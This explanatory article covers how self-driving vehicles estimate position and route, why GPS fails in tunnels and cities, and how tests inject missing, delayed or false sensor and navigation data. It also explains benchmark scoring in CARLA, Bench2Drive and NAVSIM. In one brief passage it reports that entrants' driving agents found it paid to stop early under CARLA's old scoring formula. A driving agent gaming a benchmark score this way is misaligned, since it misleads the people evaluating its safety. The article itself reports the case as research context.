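# Testing self-driving vehicles with lost GPS, missing sensor data and wrong route information

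## How a self-driving vehicle knows its position and its route

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does the steering, braking and accelerating for some or all of a trip. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) show the road as it is at that moment. The software also relies on information it cannot fully check. Other parts of the system supply an estimate of the vehicle's position, a map made earlier, and a route to the destination. Testers cut the satellite signal, drop sensor data or send a false turn command to find out whether the vehicle still drives safely when one of these inputs is missing or wrong.

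A navigation system may tell a vehicle to turn into a street blocked by roadworks, or the GPS signal may drop out, leaving the vehicle with no notice of an approaching junction. In *Evaluating Robustness over High Level Driving Instruction for Autonomous Driving*, Carton, Filliat and colleagues (2021) used these two cases to argue for a kind of test that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet run. They sent wrong directions to a driving agent, the software that turns sensor data and route information into steering, braking and acceleration. They reasoned that a human driver given an impossible direction either stops before the junction or takes one of the roads that do exist, and that the software should likewise give the road it detects priority over the command.

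### From satellite signal to steering

The chain starts with global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). The American GPS is one of them, and Russia, China and the European Union run the others. A receiver measures its distance to several satellites at once and computes its position from those distances. In open country this is good to within about 10 metres, according to Autoware's *Localization component design*, part of the public documentation of an open-source driving system. Ten metres won't pick out a lane. Joubert, Reid and Noble (2020), in *Developments in Modern GNSS and Its Impact on Autonomous Vehicle Architectures*, put the accuracy that a vehicle needs to stay in its lane at 0.50 metres on highways and 0.30 metres on city streets. Correction data from ground stations closes most of the gap. On a 1,300-kilometre drive from Seattle to San Francisco in 2019, a commercial correction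 service kept the error under 0.35 metres 95% of the time, though it could supply a corrected position for only about 95% of the drive. (Two of the three authors worked for the company that sells the service.)

An accurate position is of little use on an inaccurate map, and the two errors add up. Joubert and colleagues combine them as variances:

σ²(GNSS) + σ²(map) = σ²(total)

According to one calculation, a passenger car's estimated position on an American highway can be off sideways by 1.62 metres before the system risks placing the car in the wrong lane. The chance of exceeding that limit is meant to stay below one in 100 million per hour. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 1.62 metres must cover 5.73 standard deviations. The standard deviation of the total error, σ(total), must therefore stay under 0.28 metres, or about 0.20 metres each for GNSS and the map. This result depends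 heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution, which is least likely to hold for the rare, large errors that put a car in the wrong lane.

A vehicle can lose satellite signals, so it also tracks its own motion. An odometer counts wheel turns. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) has three accelerometers and three gyroscopes, which sense acceleration and rotation. Dead reckoning estimates the vehicle's current position from its last known position and the speed and turning measured since then. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that software has to integrate IMU measurements twice to get a position, but odometer measurements only once. A small constant error in measured acceleration therefore causes a position error that grows with the square of the elapsed time, while the position error from a constant error in wheel speed grows only in proportion to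 it.

Cameras and lidar can also supply an absolute position if there is a map to match their data against. With lidar, the software shifts and rotates the measured cloud of points until it fits a stored one. *BEVMAPMATCH* (2026) names Iterative Closest Point as the usual method and adds that such dense maps are expensive to make and maintain. Autoware gives an error of about 10 centimetres for this method in built-up areas, but warns that the match can become unstable in tunnels, on open highways, and where construction or demolition has changed the surroundings since they were mapped. Matching lane markings to a simpler map of lines locates the vehicle well across the road but less well along it, because one stretch of white line looks much like the next.

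A filter then merges all of these sources. Autoware uses an extended Kalman filter, which predicts the vehicle's position from its measured motion, compares the prediction with the position from the map match, and calculates a value in between, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. By default it does this 50 times a second. The output is a position, heading and velocity on the map, each with an uncertainty. Separate diagnostic software warns the rest of the system when the estimate looks unreliable. Engineers call the whole process localisation.

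Vehicles differ in how much they depend on localisation and maps. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, says its cars find their position by matching live sensor data to its own detailed maps instead of relying solely on GPS, which can lose signal. This protects them from a satellite outage but makes them more dependent on the map. Joubert and colleagues observed in 2020 that most driverless systems like Waymo's (Level 4 on the industry's scale, meaning no driver within a limited area and set of conditions) could not function without localisation or a map, and that a localisation failure often triggered an emergency stop. Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which a person supervises, can keep to their lane using only a camera.

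Once the vehicle has located itself on the map, a route planner searches the map for a route to the destination. In Autoware, this route is a sequence of lane identifiers from start to finish. Waymo plans its route on its map before the trip starts and may change it on the way if the road ahead proves difficult. The planner, or a program just after it, then turns the next stretch of the route into a navigation signal, and the driving agent acts on that signal and the sensor data.

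The route is in map coordinates, but the agent needs it relative to the vehicle, as in "40 metres ahead and a little to the left". Converting it requires an estimate of the vehicle's position and heading, so a correct route can yield a wrong signal if that estimate is wrong. If the estimated heading is off by five degrees, a point 40 metres ahead shifts sideways by about 3.5 metres, roughly the width of a lane. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, added substantial noise to the route paths they fed to their model, partly to imitate such localisation errors.

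### The navigation signal

*SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2026) uses "navigation signal" for any input that specifies where the agent should go, and distinguishes three forms. A command comes from a small fixed set, such as "turn left" or "go straight". A target waypoint is the next point on the route as seen from the vehicle, for instance 30 metres ahead and 4 metres to the right. An instruction is an ordinary sentence, and the paper's example is "turn right at the next intersection at 8 m/s". A route planner produces the commands and waypoints from a destination given in GPS coordinates. An instruction can come directly from the person in the car, who may ask for anything.

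Test systems often combine the forms. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, has a public competition in which each agent receives its route as a list of waypoints, each paired with one of six commands: follow the lane, go straight, turn left, turn right, change lane left, or change lane right. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, consecutive waypoints may be hundreds of metres apart and should not be an agent's main means of navigating. The criteria also suggest checking where the next waypoint lies, because "left" and "right" can be ambiguous at some junctions.

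Route commands can be misleading even when nothing has broken. Hua and colleagues show a car going straight on at a roundabout, where its path swings so far to one side that the automatic labelling marks it "turn left". They also describe a driver who has to change lanes well before a distant turn. The label at that moment is "go forward", so a model that learns from the recording cannot connect the lane change with the route. They propose giving the model more route information, namely the centre line of the planned road for the next 40 metres and text like that of a phone navigation app, with the current action, the distance and time to it, and the action after that. Tests of wrong commands therefore use a baseline of supposedly correct commands that are themselves somewhat unreliable.

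### Four faults

Information can fail at any link in this chain. It helps to distinguish four faults, mainly because the vehicle would have to detect each one differently.

Information may be missing. The vehicle may get no satellite fix in a tunnel, a camera frame may never arrive, or the connection may drop before a new route comes through. Missing information is the easiest fault to detect, at least near its source, because a program that should receive a message 50 times a second can raise an alarm when none arrives.

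A position message may arrive late. At 50 km/h a vehicle covers almost 14 metres in a second, so a position that is half a second old is about 7 metres behind the car. If the message carries an exact timestamp, the software can update the old position by dead reckoning. If the timestamp is also wrong, the software cannot detect the delay. According to Autoware, exact timestamps are one of the conditions its localisation depends on, and the estimate can become inaccurate or unstable without them.

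A position message can be wrong but plausible, for example when it arrives on time and in the right format but places the vehicle one lane over from its true position. The vehicle can detect such an error only by comparing the message with an independent source. This is why Waymo uses two separate inertial systems that check each other, and why Joubert and colleagues pay attention to "integrity", the ability of a GNSS receiver to give a trustworthy alert when its output may be unreliable.

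The route may also contradict the road ahead. The vehicle's position can be right and its route can agree with the map, but the street is closed. A stale map, one that was once correct but no longer matches the road, causes this fault. Comparing GNSS with the IMU and the map won't reveal it, because all three agree. Only the cameras, radar and lidar can detect it. A navigation-scene conflict occurs when the road ahead makes following the navigation signal unsafe or impossible.

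These categories overlap. "Turn left" at a junction with no left turn is a plausible message that the road contradicts. A fault can also change type as it passes from one component to the next, as in the second of Carton and colleagues' opening cases. The GPS signal is missing at the receiver, but the driving agent keeps receiving "follow lane", the default command between junctions, even as the vehicle approaches a junction. An alarm that only checks for missing input to the agent would not detect this. A tester can study the same fault by deleting the GPS reading or by feeding the agent a stale "follow lane", and the two tests may well give different results.

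### Overruling the route

How the vehicle uses the navigation signal depends on how engineers have built the driving software. In a modular system, separate programs detect objects, plan the path and control the vehicle, and each passes on its result in a form that people can inspect. The navigation signal is one input to a behaviour planner. In the classical design described by Xie and colleagues, this planner follows written rules and reconciles the signal with traffic lights, pedestrians and other local conditions before the vehicle acts. For example, a programmer can write a rule that the vehicle must not enter a lane with a barrier across it, even if the route goes through it.

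Autoware also validates planned trajectories independently of the planning modules. When a trajectory is incorrect, it starts an emergency response or makes an alternative path. A route selector can also replace the normal route with one for a minimal risk manoeuvre, which takes the vehicle to a safe stop. Carton and colleagues call it "natural" for modular systems to give the road priority over the command. That seems right, but the rule about barriers has no effect if the detector misses the barrier.

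An end-to-end model has no such place to put a rule. One trained network maps sensor data to a planned path or directly to the controls, so any ability to judge the route must come from training. Much of that training consists of imitating recorded drives in which the command was correct. According to Carton and colleagues, the imitation-trained agent in their test performed poorly because its training data contained no cases of error, so it never learned how to react to them.

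Carton and colleagues' agents have a branched design, with a separate set of outputs for each command. The incoming command selects which set drives the car, so "turn left" activates the turn-left branch whether or not there is a left turn. That branch could still steer straight on, but only if it learned to do so in training. Designers chose branches because an agent follows commands more reliably with them than when the command is just one more numerical input, but the same design may also make the agent more likely to follow wrong commands.

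Xie and colleagues note that a human or expert driver approaching a lane change makes two decisions, whether it is safe to follow the route now and how to move, but the recording contains only the resulting path. Two scenes can look nearly alike and carry the same signal, yet in one the driver changes lanes immediately and in the other the driver waits for a car to pass. The network has to learn from many such examples that the difference comes from a decision about safety.

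The question has become more pressing with vision-language-action models (VLAs), end-to-end models built on a language model that can also take written or spoken instructions. Xie and colleagues note that the Chinese carmaker Li Auto has already put one in customers' cars and that NVIDIA is bringing its own, Alpamayo, to the Mercedes-Benz CLA. These models must learn both when to follow the driver's instructions and when to overrule them. An agent that ignores every instruction will look very safe in a test with only unsafe instructions, so Xie and colleagues also test whether agents follow safe ones.

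### CARLA, Bench2Drive and NAVSIM

Tests of driving agents are either open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the agent receives recorded sensor data, and the tester compares its plan with what the human driver did next, usually by measuring the distance between the two paths. In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions change the sensor data it receives next. Suppose a false command shifts the agent's planned path half a metre towards a wall in the first second. An open-loop test records a half-metre error and continues with the next recorded scene. In a closed-loop test, the car moves closer to the wall, and the tester can see whether the agent recovers or hits it.

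CARLA tests agents in closed loop on set routes through simulated cities, suburbs and countryside, in varied weather and at night as well as by day. Its main measure is the Driving Score. For each route,

Driving Score = R × P

where R is the percentage of the route that the agent completed and P is a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. The final figure is the average over all routes, with a maximum of 100. Two versions of P are in use. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, every infraction multiplies P by a fixed number: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a static object and 0.70 for running a red light. An agent that finishes its route but hits one car and runs one red light gets 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. Since March 2025 the competition has used a gentler formula, P = 1/(1 + Σ c × n), where n counts the infractions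 of each type and c is that type's weight (1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle, 0.60 for a static object, 0.40 for a red light). The same drive now scores about 48. CARLA made the change because entrants had found it paid to stop early, and it advises against comparing scores from the two versions.

CARLA also ends a run when the agent strays more than 30 metres from the assigned route or takes no action for 180 simulated seconds. In a test with a false route, an agent that rightly leaves the route, or stops and stays stopped, therefore cannot complete the remaining distance.

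Bench2Drive runs on the same simulator, with traffic that reacts to the agent. CARLA's official routes are 7 to 10 kilometres long, and with multiplied penalties almost all agents scored below 10 on them, which made the agents hard to tell apart. Bench2Drive instead uses 220 short routes, each built around one traffic situation. It keeps the older, multiplied Driving Score and adds a success rate, the percentage of routes that the agent finishes in time and without an infraction. The success rate is much stricter, since running one red light takes 30 points off a route's Driving Score but makes the whole route a failure. Xie and colleagues' SafeDriveVLA reaches a Driving Score of 88.16 and a success rate of 68.64%. UniAD, an older end-to-end model, scored 45.81 and 16.36% in Hua and colleagues' comparison.

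NAVSIM uses recordings of real driving. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes the procedure: the agent receives camera and lidar data, its own speed and acceleration, and a command (left, straight or right), and plans its path once for the next four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along that path in steps of a tenth of a second while everyone else on the road does what they did in the recording. The result is the PDM Score (PDMS), named after a rule-based planner, the Predictive Driver Model:

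PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area. Each is 1 if the car meets the condition and 0 if not, so one at-fault crash with another road user reduces the score for that scene to 0, though hitting a static object only halves it. EP is progress along the route compared with what a safe planner could have achieved, TTC is 1 if the car always keeps a minimum time to collision, and C is comfort. Papers usually multiply the result by 100. A plan that is safe and smooth but makes no progress can still score 7/12, or about 58, which matters when an agent reacts to a strange command by braking.

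NAVSIM excludes scenes that are too easy and scenes where even the human driver's path scored badly. On the remaining scenes, human drivers average 95, while a car that just holds its speed and heading scores 22. The best models score nearly as high as the human drivers. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6 for a camera-only model trained with extra simulated data.

NAVSIM is open-loop on the definition above, because the agent never sees the consequences of its plan, but papers label it differently. Hua and colleagues head their NAVSIM results "closed-loop metrics", while *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) classes PDMS as open-loop. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it "open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics". *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced NAVSIM v2, which comes closer to a closed loop by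 adding a second round of synthetic views that depend on what the agent did in the first. Its extended score, EPDMS, also counts traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, so an EPDMS and a PDMS are not comparable even for the same model.

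## What happens to the position estimate in a tunnel or between tall buildings

A tunnel blocks satellite signals completely. Tall buildings block some signals and reflect others, so the receiver keeps reporting positions, but some are badly wrong. In both places the vehicle relies on its other sensors and its map. How far it can drive this way depends on how fast the position error grows and whether the vehicle can detect the growth.

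### Blocked and reflected signals

A GNSS receiver calculates its distance to a satellite from the time the signal took to arrive. A signal that bounces off a building travels further than a straight line, so the calculated distance is too long. Lee, Seo and Kassas (2022), in *Urban Road Safety Prediction*, distinguish four reception conditions in city streets: only the direct signal, the direct signal with reflections, only reflections, or no signal.

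When the receiver picks up both the direct signal and a reflection, the error has an upper limit. A reflection that arrives late enough (after a detour of more than about 450 metres, for the standard civilian GPS signal) has no effect, because the receiver can still track the direct signal. When a building hides the satellite and only the reflection gets through, the measured distance is wrong by the full length of the detour, and the position error can be arbitrarily large. This happens less often than receiving both signals, but no correction service can fix it. A ground station can correct only errors that it shares with the car, such as delays in the atmosphere, and it doesn't receive the reflection from a building next to the car.

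Satellite reception can differ between lanes, because a building may block a satellite's signal in one lane but not the next. Lorries can also block signals. Lee and colleagues calculated that a car 1.7 metres high with dump trucks alongside could lose every satellite lower than about 33 degrees above the horizon.

A reflected signal is harder to notice than a blocked one because the receiver keeps reporting positions that look normal. The receiver can still check the signals by calculating its position several times, each time from a different subset of the satellites in view. If the results nearly agree, the signals are probably sound, but if leaving out one satellite changes the result a lot, that satellite's signal is suspect. This check, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, needs at least six satellites to find and exclude a single bad one. It works poorly between tall buildings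 because fewer satellites are visible there and several signals may be wrong at once.

### How dead-reckoning error grows

Without satellites, the vehicle falls back on dead reckoning. LibreTexts' *A Practical Example Dead Reckoning* gives the usual equations, where φ is the heading, r the measured turn rate, U the speed, and x and y the position:

dφ/dt = r

dx/dt = U cos φ

dy/dt = U sin φ

The software adds up the turn rate to get a heading, then adds up small steps in that direction to get a position. An error in the measured speed therefore has a different effect from an error in the measured turn rate.

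If the speed sensor reads too high or too low by a fixed percentage (a scale error), the estimated distance is wrong by the same percentage:

error along the road = scale error × distance

A gyroscope usually has a small constant error, or bias, so that it reports a slight turn while the car is driving straight. The heading error is then the bias multiplied by the time. The estimated position slides sideways at a rate equal to the speed times the heading error (in radians), and this rate itself keeps growing. Adding it up over the whole outage gives:

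sideways error ≈ ½ × speed × bias × time²

One of the drift models in *Automotive-Radar-Based 50-cm Urban Positioning* (2020) has a heading error that grows in proportion to time and a position error that grows with the square of time.

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) takes 100 seconds to drive through a straight tunnel 2 km long. Suppose its speed sensor has a scale error of 0.5%, its gyroscope has a bias of 0.01 degrees per second, and nothing corrects either error.

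| Time without satellites | Distance driven | Error along the road | Sideways error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 200 m | 1 m | 0.2 m |
| 40 s | 800 m | 4 m | 2.8 m |
| 100 s | 2,000 m | 10 m | about 17 m |

The sideways error is still tiny after 10 seconds, but by the end of the tunnel it is almost five lanes wide. Slow traffic makes it worse. At 10 m/s the car takes 200 seconds to drive through the same tunnel, and the sideways error reaches 35 metres, while the error along the road is still 10 metres. A heading that is one degree off at the entrance adds another 35 metres sideways over 2 km.

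A scale error of 0.5% is realistic. In *Versatile Land Navigation Using Inertial Sensors and Odometry* (2014), the odometer's scale differed by 0.6% between the outward and return legs of one trip. Continuous self-calibration and a very good gyroscope reduced the position error to 0.2–0.3% of the distance travelled, which would be 4 to 6 metres at the end of this tunnel. *Map-aided Dead-reckoning* (2016) attributes speed errors to wheel slip, rounding in the speed signal and tyre pressure. Slopes also add error, because the wheels measure distance along the slope while a flat map shows horizontal distance. The difference is about 0.4% on a 5-degree slope.

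Most outages are shorter than 100 seconds. In a 2018 data set cited by Joubert and colleagues, which covers 30,000 km driven mostly on highways, half of the gaps in the most precise type of satellite fix lasted 10 seconds or less and 80% lasted 40 seconds or less. Cameras can also help with dead reckoning by tracking how the scene moves from one frame to the next. The camera-based method in *BEV-ODOM2* (2025) had a median sideways error of 0.33 to 0.37 metres after 10 seconds on recorded drives in Oxford. The paper compares this with a limit of 1.83 metres, half the width of a lane. That limit is generous, because a car that far off centre has half its width in the next lane.

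### Alert limits and protection levels

The largest safe position error depends on the road. Reid, Houts and colleagues at Ford calculated it for American roads in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They used a term from aviation, the alert limit, for the largest position error that is still safe for what the vehicle is doing. A car has to stay inside its lane, so its limit depends mainly on the geometry of the vehicle and the road. The largest passenger vehicles are 2.1 metres wide and a freeway lane is 3.6 metres wide, which leaves 0.75 metres on each side. Allowing for bends and heading errors reduces the sideways limit to 0.57 metres. Local streets have narrower lanes and tighter bends, so the limit there is 0.29 metres, both sideways and along the road.

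These limits are much stricter than the 1.62-metre margin in the first section because keeping the whole car inside its lane takes more accuracy than telling which lane it is in.

The vehicle can't measure its own position error because it doesn't know its true position. Instead, it calculates a protection level, a bound that the true error should exceed only with a very small probability. Reid and colleagues set this probability at about one in 100 million per hour of driving. The vehicle can use the position estimate only while the protection level is below the alert limit. Otherwise, the estimate counts as unavailable, even if it happens to be accurate.

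By this standard, ordinary dead reckoning alone can get a car through an underpass but not through a tunnel, as the worked example shows. If 0.5% and 0.01 degrees per second are standard deviations of normally distributed errors, and the position and heading at the tunnel entrance are perfect, the protection level is 5.73 times the errors in the table, by the same calculation as in the first section. It exceeds the freeway limit of 1.40 metres along the road after about 50 metres of tunnel, or 2.5 seconds, and the limit of 0.57 metres sideways after 7.5 seconds.

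In *Beyond Dead Reckoning*, Saad Saoud, Rakha and colleagues (2026) turn the comparison into a status that a tunnel positioning service would send to the vehicle along with the position. The status is "nominal" when the protection level is within the alert limit and the other checks pass. It is "degraded" when the protection level is above the limit or some of the sensors have dropped out. It is "fallback" when the timing or the error bound is invalid, or when the service may have mixed up two vehicles. A later section covers how the vehicle should respond to a warning.

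Satellite positioning alone is far from meeting these limits in a city. Lee and colleagues used three-dimensional building maps to predict the protection level along streets in Irvine and Riverside, California, assuming that the car was in the worst lane and surrounded by tall vehicles. When they drove the streets with a receiver, the protection level calculated from the real signals never exceeded the prediction, so a car could use these predictions to choose its route in advance. But the acceptable level in their example was 10 metres, more than 30 times the limit for a local street.

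They also compared four routes from Costa Mesa to Irvine. The average protection levels were similar, but one route failed their test because it had more than 150 continuous metres without a usable position. The rule against long gaps makes sense because dead-reckoning error keeps growing until the next good fix, so ten 10-second gaps, each followed by a good fix, do far less harm than one 100-second gap.

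### Why lane markings fix only the sideways error

A camera that can see the lane markings stops most of the sideways drift. In *Global Navigation Satellite System/Inertial Measurement Unit/Camera/HD Map Integrated Localization* (2024), the software fits a curve to the lane lines in the camera image and projects the lane lines from a detailed map into the same image. It then looks for the forward shift, sideways shift and rotation that line up the two sets. If the position estimate is half a metre too far left, the two sets don't match, and the software can correct the estimate.

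On a straight road, the image looks almost the same when the car moves forward, so the error along the road keeps growing with the distance driven. Bends help because their shape shows roughly how far along the road the car is. Objects with a fixed place on the map, such as painted arrows, signs or emergency equipment on the tunnel wall, also help.

Position error along the road matters most at exits and junctions. The planner times commands such as "change lane right" or "turn right" by comparing the vehicle's estimated position with the route. If the estimate is 10 metres behind the car, the command comes 10 metres late, or half a second at 20 m/s. A long motorway exit lane leaves room for that delay, but at a city junction just beyond the tunnel, the car may already be level with the kerb when the command comes. With an error of 100 metres or more, the car may pass the exit before the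 command arrives, even if it has stayed in its lane. Reid and colleagues chose their along-road limit for freeways partly with ramps in mind, since lane geometry alone would have allowed an error of several metres.

### Measurements in real tunnels

The same 2024 paper describes a test in Nanjing, China, on a 36 km city route with nine tunnels totaling 12.86 km, about 35% of the route. The car had an affordable GNSS and motion sensor unit, an ordinary webcam, a wheel speed sensor and the detailed map. The software used satellite positions outside the tunnels and switched to matching lane lines inside them. The reference position came from a much more expensive GNSS and motion sensor unit, whose data was corrected afterwards.

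With the camera and map, 99% of sideways errors over the whole trip were under 0.29 metres. Along the road, 90% of errors were under 3.25 metres and 99% were under 7.1 metres. With only GNSS and the motion sensors, 99% of errors were under 126 metres sideways and 232 metres along the road. The camera and map reduced these 99% limits by a factor of more than 400 sideways and about 33 along the road.

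These figures include the 65% of the route outside the tunnels, where satellites were usually available. One error in ten was above 3.25 metres along the road, and the paper reports that the largest errors were mainly in tunnels and under overpasses. If all the errors above 3.25 metres had been in tunnels, they would have affected more than a quarter of the tunnel driving, and each would have been over twice the 1.40-metre limit. A 99% result is also weak evidence of whether a system meets a requirement of one failure in 100 million hours.

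The largest errors in the direction of travel, more than 6 metres, came at the start of two tunnels that run deep under a lake. The paper attributes them to the sudden change in height, because its model of the car's motion assumes a flat road. This can only be part of the reason. On a 5-degree slope, that assumption overstates the horizontal distance travelled by about 0.4%, so a 6-metre error would take about 1.5 km to build up. A slope also changes how the lane lines ahead look to the camera, which may matter more.

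Choi, Sa and colleagues (2025) drove a Kia EV6 both ways through two expressway tunnels near Seoul, the Suri (about 1.8 km) and the Suam (about 1.2 km), for *A Study on High-Precision Vehicle Navigation for Autonomous Driving*. Their system combined GPS, motion sensors, the car's own data, cameras and lidar. They also trained it to recognise 18 types of object found in tunnels, including fire equipment, alarms and emergency exits. Recognising these could in principle correct the error along the road. The largest error was 1.14 metres, which they judged good enough for ordinary navigation but not for automated driving, where they wanted less than 0.50 metres. They concluded that long tunnels need their own positioning equipment, such as radio beacons or transmitters that imitate GPS. The paper gives only the largest error and doesn't separate sideways error from error along the road, so the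 result is hard to compare with the Nanjing drive.

A cheaper method is to use the planned route in place of the missing satellite signals. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Constrained Robust Fusion Estimation for MEMS/GNSS Integrated Navigation of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, tested this with a Xiaomi YU7 in a long spiral tunnel in Hebei province, China. Their software shifts and rotates the recent dead-reckoning track until it fits the route, then feeds the result to the localisation filter as if it were a position measurement. On the longest stretch, the position estimate from dead reckoning alone strayed up to 386 metres from the route. With route matching, the maximum was 22.7 metres and the average 0.75 metres. On a curved stretch, the maximum fell only from 32.6 to 27.5 metres.

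Those distances are deviations from the route, not from the car's true position. A method that pulls the estimate towards the route will almost inevitably score well on this measure, because even an estimate 20 metres too far along the right road still lies on the route. Cui and colleagues say the method is less reliable on long straight roads, in parallel tunnels and at ramps and junctions, and they plan to repeat the test with an independent reference. The route itself may also be wrong. If the car has taken a different branch from the planned one, for instance because of a closure inside the tunnel, the software may fit its track to the planned road, and the wrong position would then match the wrong route.

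Lidar doesn't guarantee a good position estimate either. *GNSS/Multi-Sensor Fusion Using Continuous-Time Factor Graph Optimization for Robust Localization* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that an established method that relies mainly on lidar lost its position after the car entered a tunnel in Cologne and did not recover, although the drive included only 145 metres of tunnel. The method calculates its movement by lining up successive lidar scans, which stopped lining up correctly.

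### The satellite fix at the tunnel exit

In Nanjing, the errors along the road disappeared as soon as the satellite signal came back. But near the mouth of a tunnel, a receiver may pick up signals from only part of the sky, and the hillside or nearby walls can reflect them. The first positions after the tunnel can then be closely grouped but all several metres to one side of the true position. Saad Saoud and colleagues call this a "false satellite return".

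A localisation filter is particularly vulnerable to this after a long outage, because by the end of the tunnel its own uncertainty is large. In one dimension, the share of the gap that the filter closes in a single step is

weight = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the filter's estimate and R the stated variance of the satellite fix. If the standard deviations are 10 metres for the estimate and 1 metre for the fix, the weight is 100/101, or 99%. A fix that is 8 metres off then moves the estimate by 7.9 metres, even if the estimate was exactly right before. The route, as seen from the car, jumps by the same amount. A waypoint that was straight ahead may now appear to be two lanes over.

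Saad Saoud and colleagues propose to treat the returning fix as a candidate until it has passed a series of checks, which they call guarded reacquisition. The software first predicts what the receiver should report, given the estimate from the tunnel. It then compares the difference with the combined uncertainty. In one dimension the test is

d² = (fix − prediction)² / (P + R)

and d² must stay below a threshold for several fixes in a row. The fix must also lie on a drivable part of the map, agree with the car's motion and carry a valid timestamp. Only then does the filter start to use it, with a weight that can increase gradually. If the disagreement persists, the system lowers its confidence or goes into fallback, and it does not jump to the new position. The fix at the entrance has to pass checks too, since any error in it carries through the whole tunnel.

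The test becomes less able to catch a bad fix as the position estimate grows more uncertain, which is when the car needs the test most. With standard deviations of 1 metre for both the estimate and the fix, a gap of 8 metres gives d² = 32, far above any sensible threshold. With 10 metres for the estimate, the same gap gives 0.63 and passes. After a long tunnel with no landmarks, the car therefore has to rely on the other checks. Checking against the map can catch a fix that puts the car in a wall, but probably not one that puts it 8 metres further along the correct lane. If the estimate's stated uncertainty is too small, the software rejects good fixes. The threshold and the number of consecutive fixes have to balance these risks against the time it takes to get a usable position back. Saad Saoud and colleagues don't propose values for either, and their paper presents a design without measurements.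 They suggest feeding in deliberately biased fixes and comparing guarded return with immediate return.

The systems from the measured drives handle the exit more simply. The Nanjing software switches back to GNSS when the map shows that the tunnel has ended. Cui and colleagues reset the filter's uncertainty when the satellites return, which makes the change in position less sudden, but the new position can still be wrong.

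### Overconfident and false positions

All of this depends on accurate uncertainty estimates. If the estimate for a sensor is too small, the protection level will also be too small and can stay below the alert limit while the true error is above it. Reid and colleagues call this hazardous misleading information. It is worse than having no position, because the vehicle keeps driving normally.

Zhang and colleagues found that a low-cost receiver they drove through Aachen, Düsseldorf and Cologne misjudged its own accuracy. In Aachen it reported a standard deviation of 0.24 metres, but its largest error was 12.9 metres. In one drive in Cologne it overstated its error, reporting a standard deviation of 52 metres when the largest error was under 22 metres. A filter cannot reliably use such estimates to weight the position fixes.

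On that Cologne drive, which included 276 metres of tunnel, combining the receiver's positions with lidar, a speed sensor and motion sensors raised the average error from 3.1 metres to 7.7 metres. Zhang and colleagues blame the wrong uncertainties and very poor height values, which also upset the lidar calculation. When they replaced the receiver's positions with the raw distances to individual satellites, and combined these with lidar and motion sensors, the average error fell to 0.40 metres. These averages leave out many of the worst places, because they could calculate errors only where a better receiver had a precise fix, which was 57% of the drive.

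*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) used recorded drives to show that deliberately false satellite signals can also mislead a production-grade localisation system that combines GPS, motion sensors and lidar.

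## How tests remove or corrupt sensor and position data

A real tunnel causes one kind of GPS outage in one place, and the traffic around the car is different each time. To repeat an outage exactly or try a longer one, testers have to create it themselves. They can do this with fault injection, which means deliberately removing, delaying or corrupting data inside a system to see how it behaves. In a simulator, they can inject faults thousands of times without endangering anyone.

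### The steps of a fault-injection test

The tester first decides which data to corrupt and where to intercept it. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes a simple method for a simulated camera in CARLA. At every simulation step, a program alters the camera's image before passing it to the driving agent. A similar program could intercept position messages.

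The tester next chooses the kind of fault. Suppose a car drives along a straight road at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and receives a position message ten times a second. Six common faults would affect those messages as follows.

| Fault | What the software receives | Error in the received position |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | No messages | No position received, so dead reckoning takes over |
| Freeze | The last position, over and over | Grows by 15 m every second |
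| Delay of 0.5 s | Every position half a second late | 7.5 m behind the car |
| Noise | The true position plus a new random error each time | Scattered around zero |
| Steady offset | Positions 3.5 m too far left from the start | One lane, throughout |
| Jump | True positions, then suddenly positions 3.5 m too far left | Zero, then one lane |

A freeze looks much like a cut, but the messages keep arriving on time, so an alarm for missing messages won't go off. The jump and the steady offset end with the same error, but the jump is easier to catch because no car moves 3.5 metres sideways in a tenth of a second.

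The tester also sets when the fault starts, how long it lasts and how severe it is. The start time matters a great deal because a one-second camera cut may have no effect on an empty straight road but send the car off the road in a bend. Testing several severity levels is better than testing one, since the useful result is the level at which the vehicle begins to fail. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) tests its camera and lidar faults at several severity levels. It records whether the vehicle completed the course and how it failed. It also records the vehicle's average distance from the intended path, which can reveal worse driving before the vehicle fails.

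Finally, the tester runs the same route with and without the fault. The 2020 camera study repeated its fault-free "golden runs" with failures that included black images, blur, dead pixels, a broken lens, and dirt, ice or rain on the lens. Each failure was applied to every image of the run. The whole test took 2,700 runs, or about 80 hours of simulated driving. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for unfamiliar road situations, also pairs every altered route with an unaltered one.

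Without the clean run, a tester cannot tell whether the fault caused a crash or the agent would have crashed anyway. Many agents fail often even on clean data. UniAD, for example, completes 36 of the 220 Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, a success rate of 16.36%. A fault can lower that rate only by making UniAD fail some of those 36 routes. The Driving Score can also fall on the other 184, so it is the more sensitive measure for a weak agent.

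### openpilot's localisation tests

openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to ordinary cars. Its programmers wrote a set of automatic tests for its localisation program, which show fault injection in its simplest form. The tests take a recording of one real drive from September 2023, delete or alter some of the sensor messages, and run the localisation program on the result. They then compare the new output with the original.

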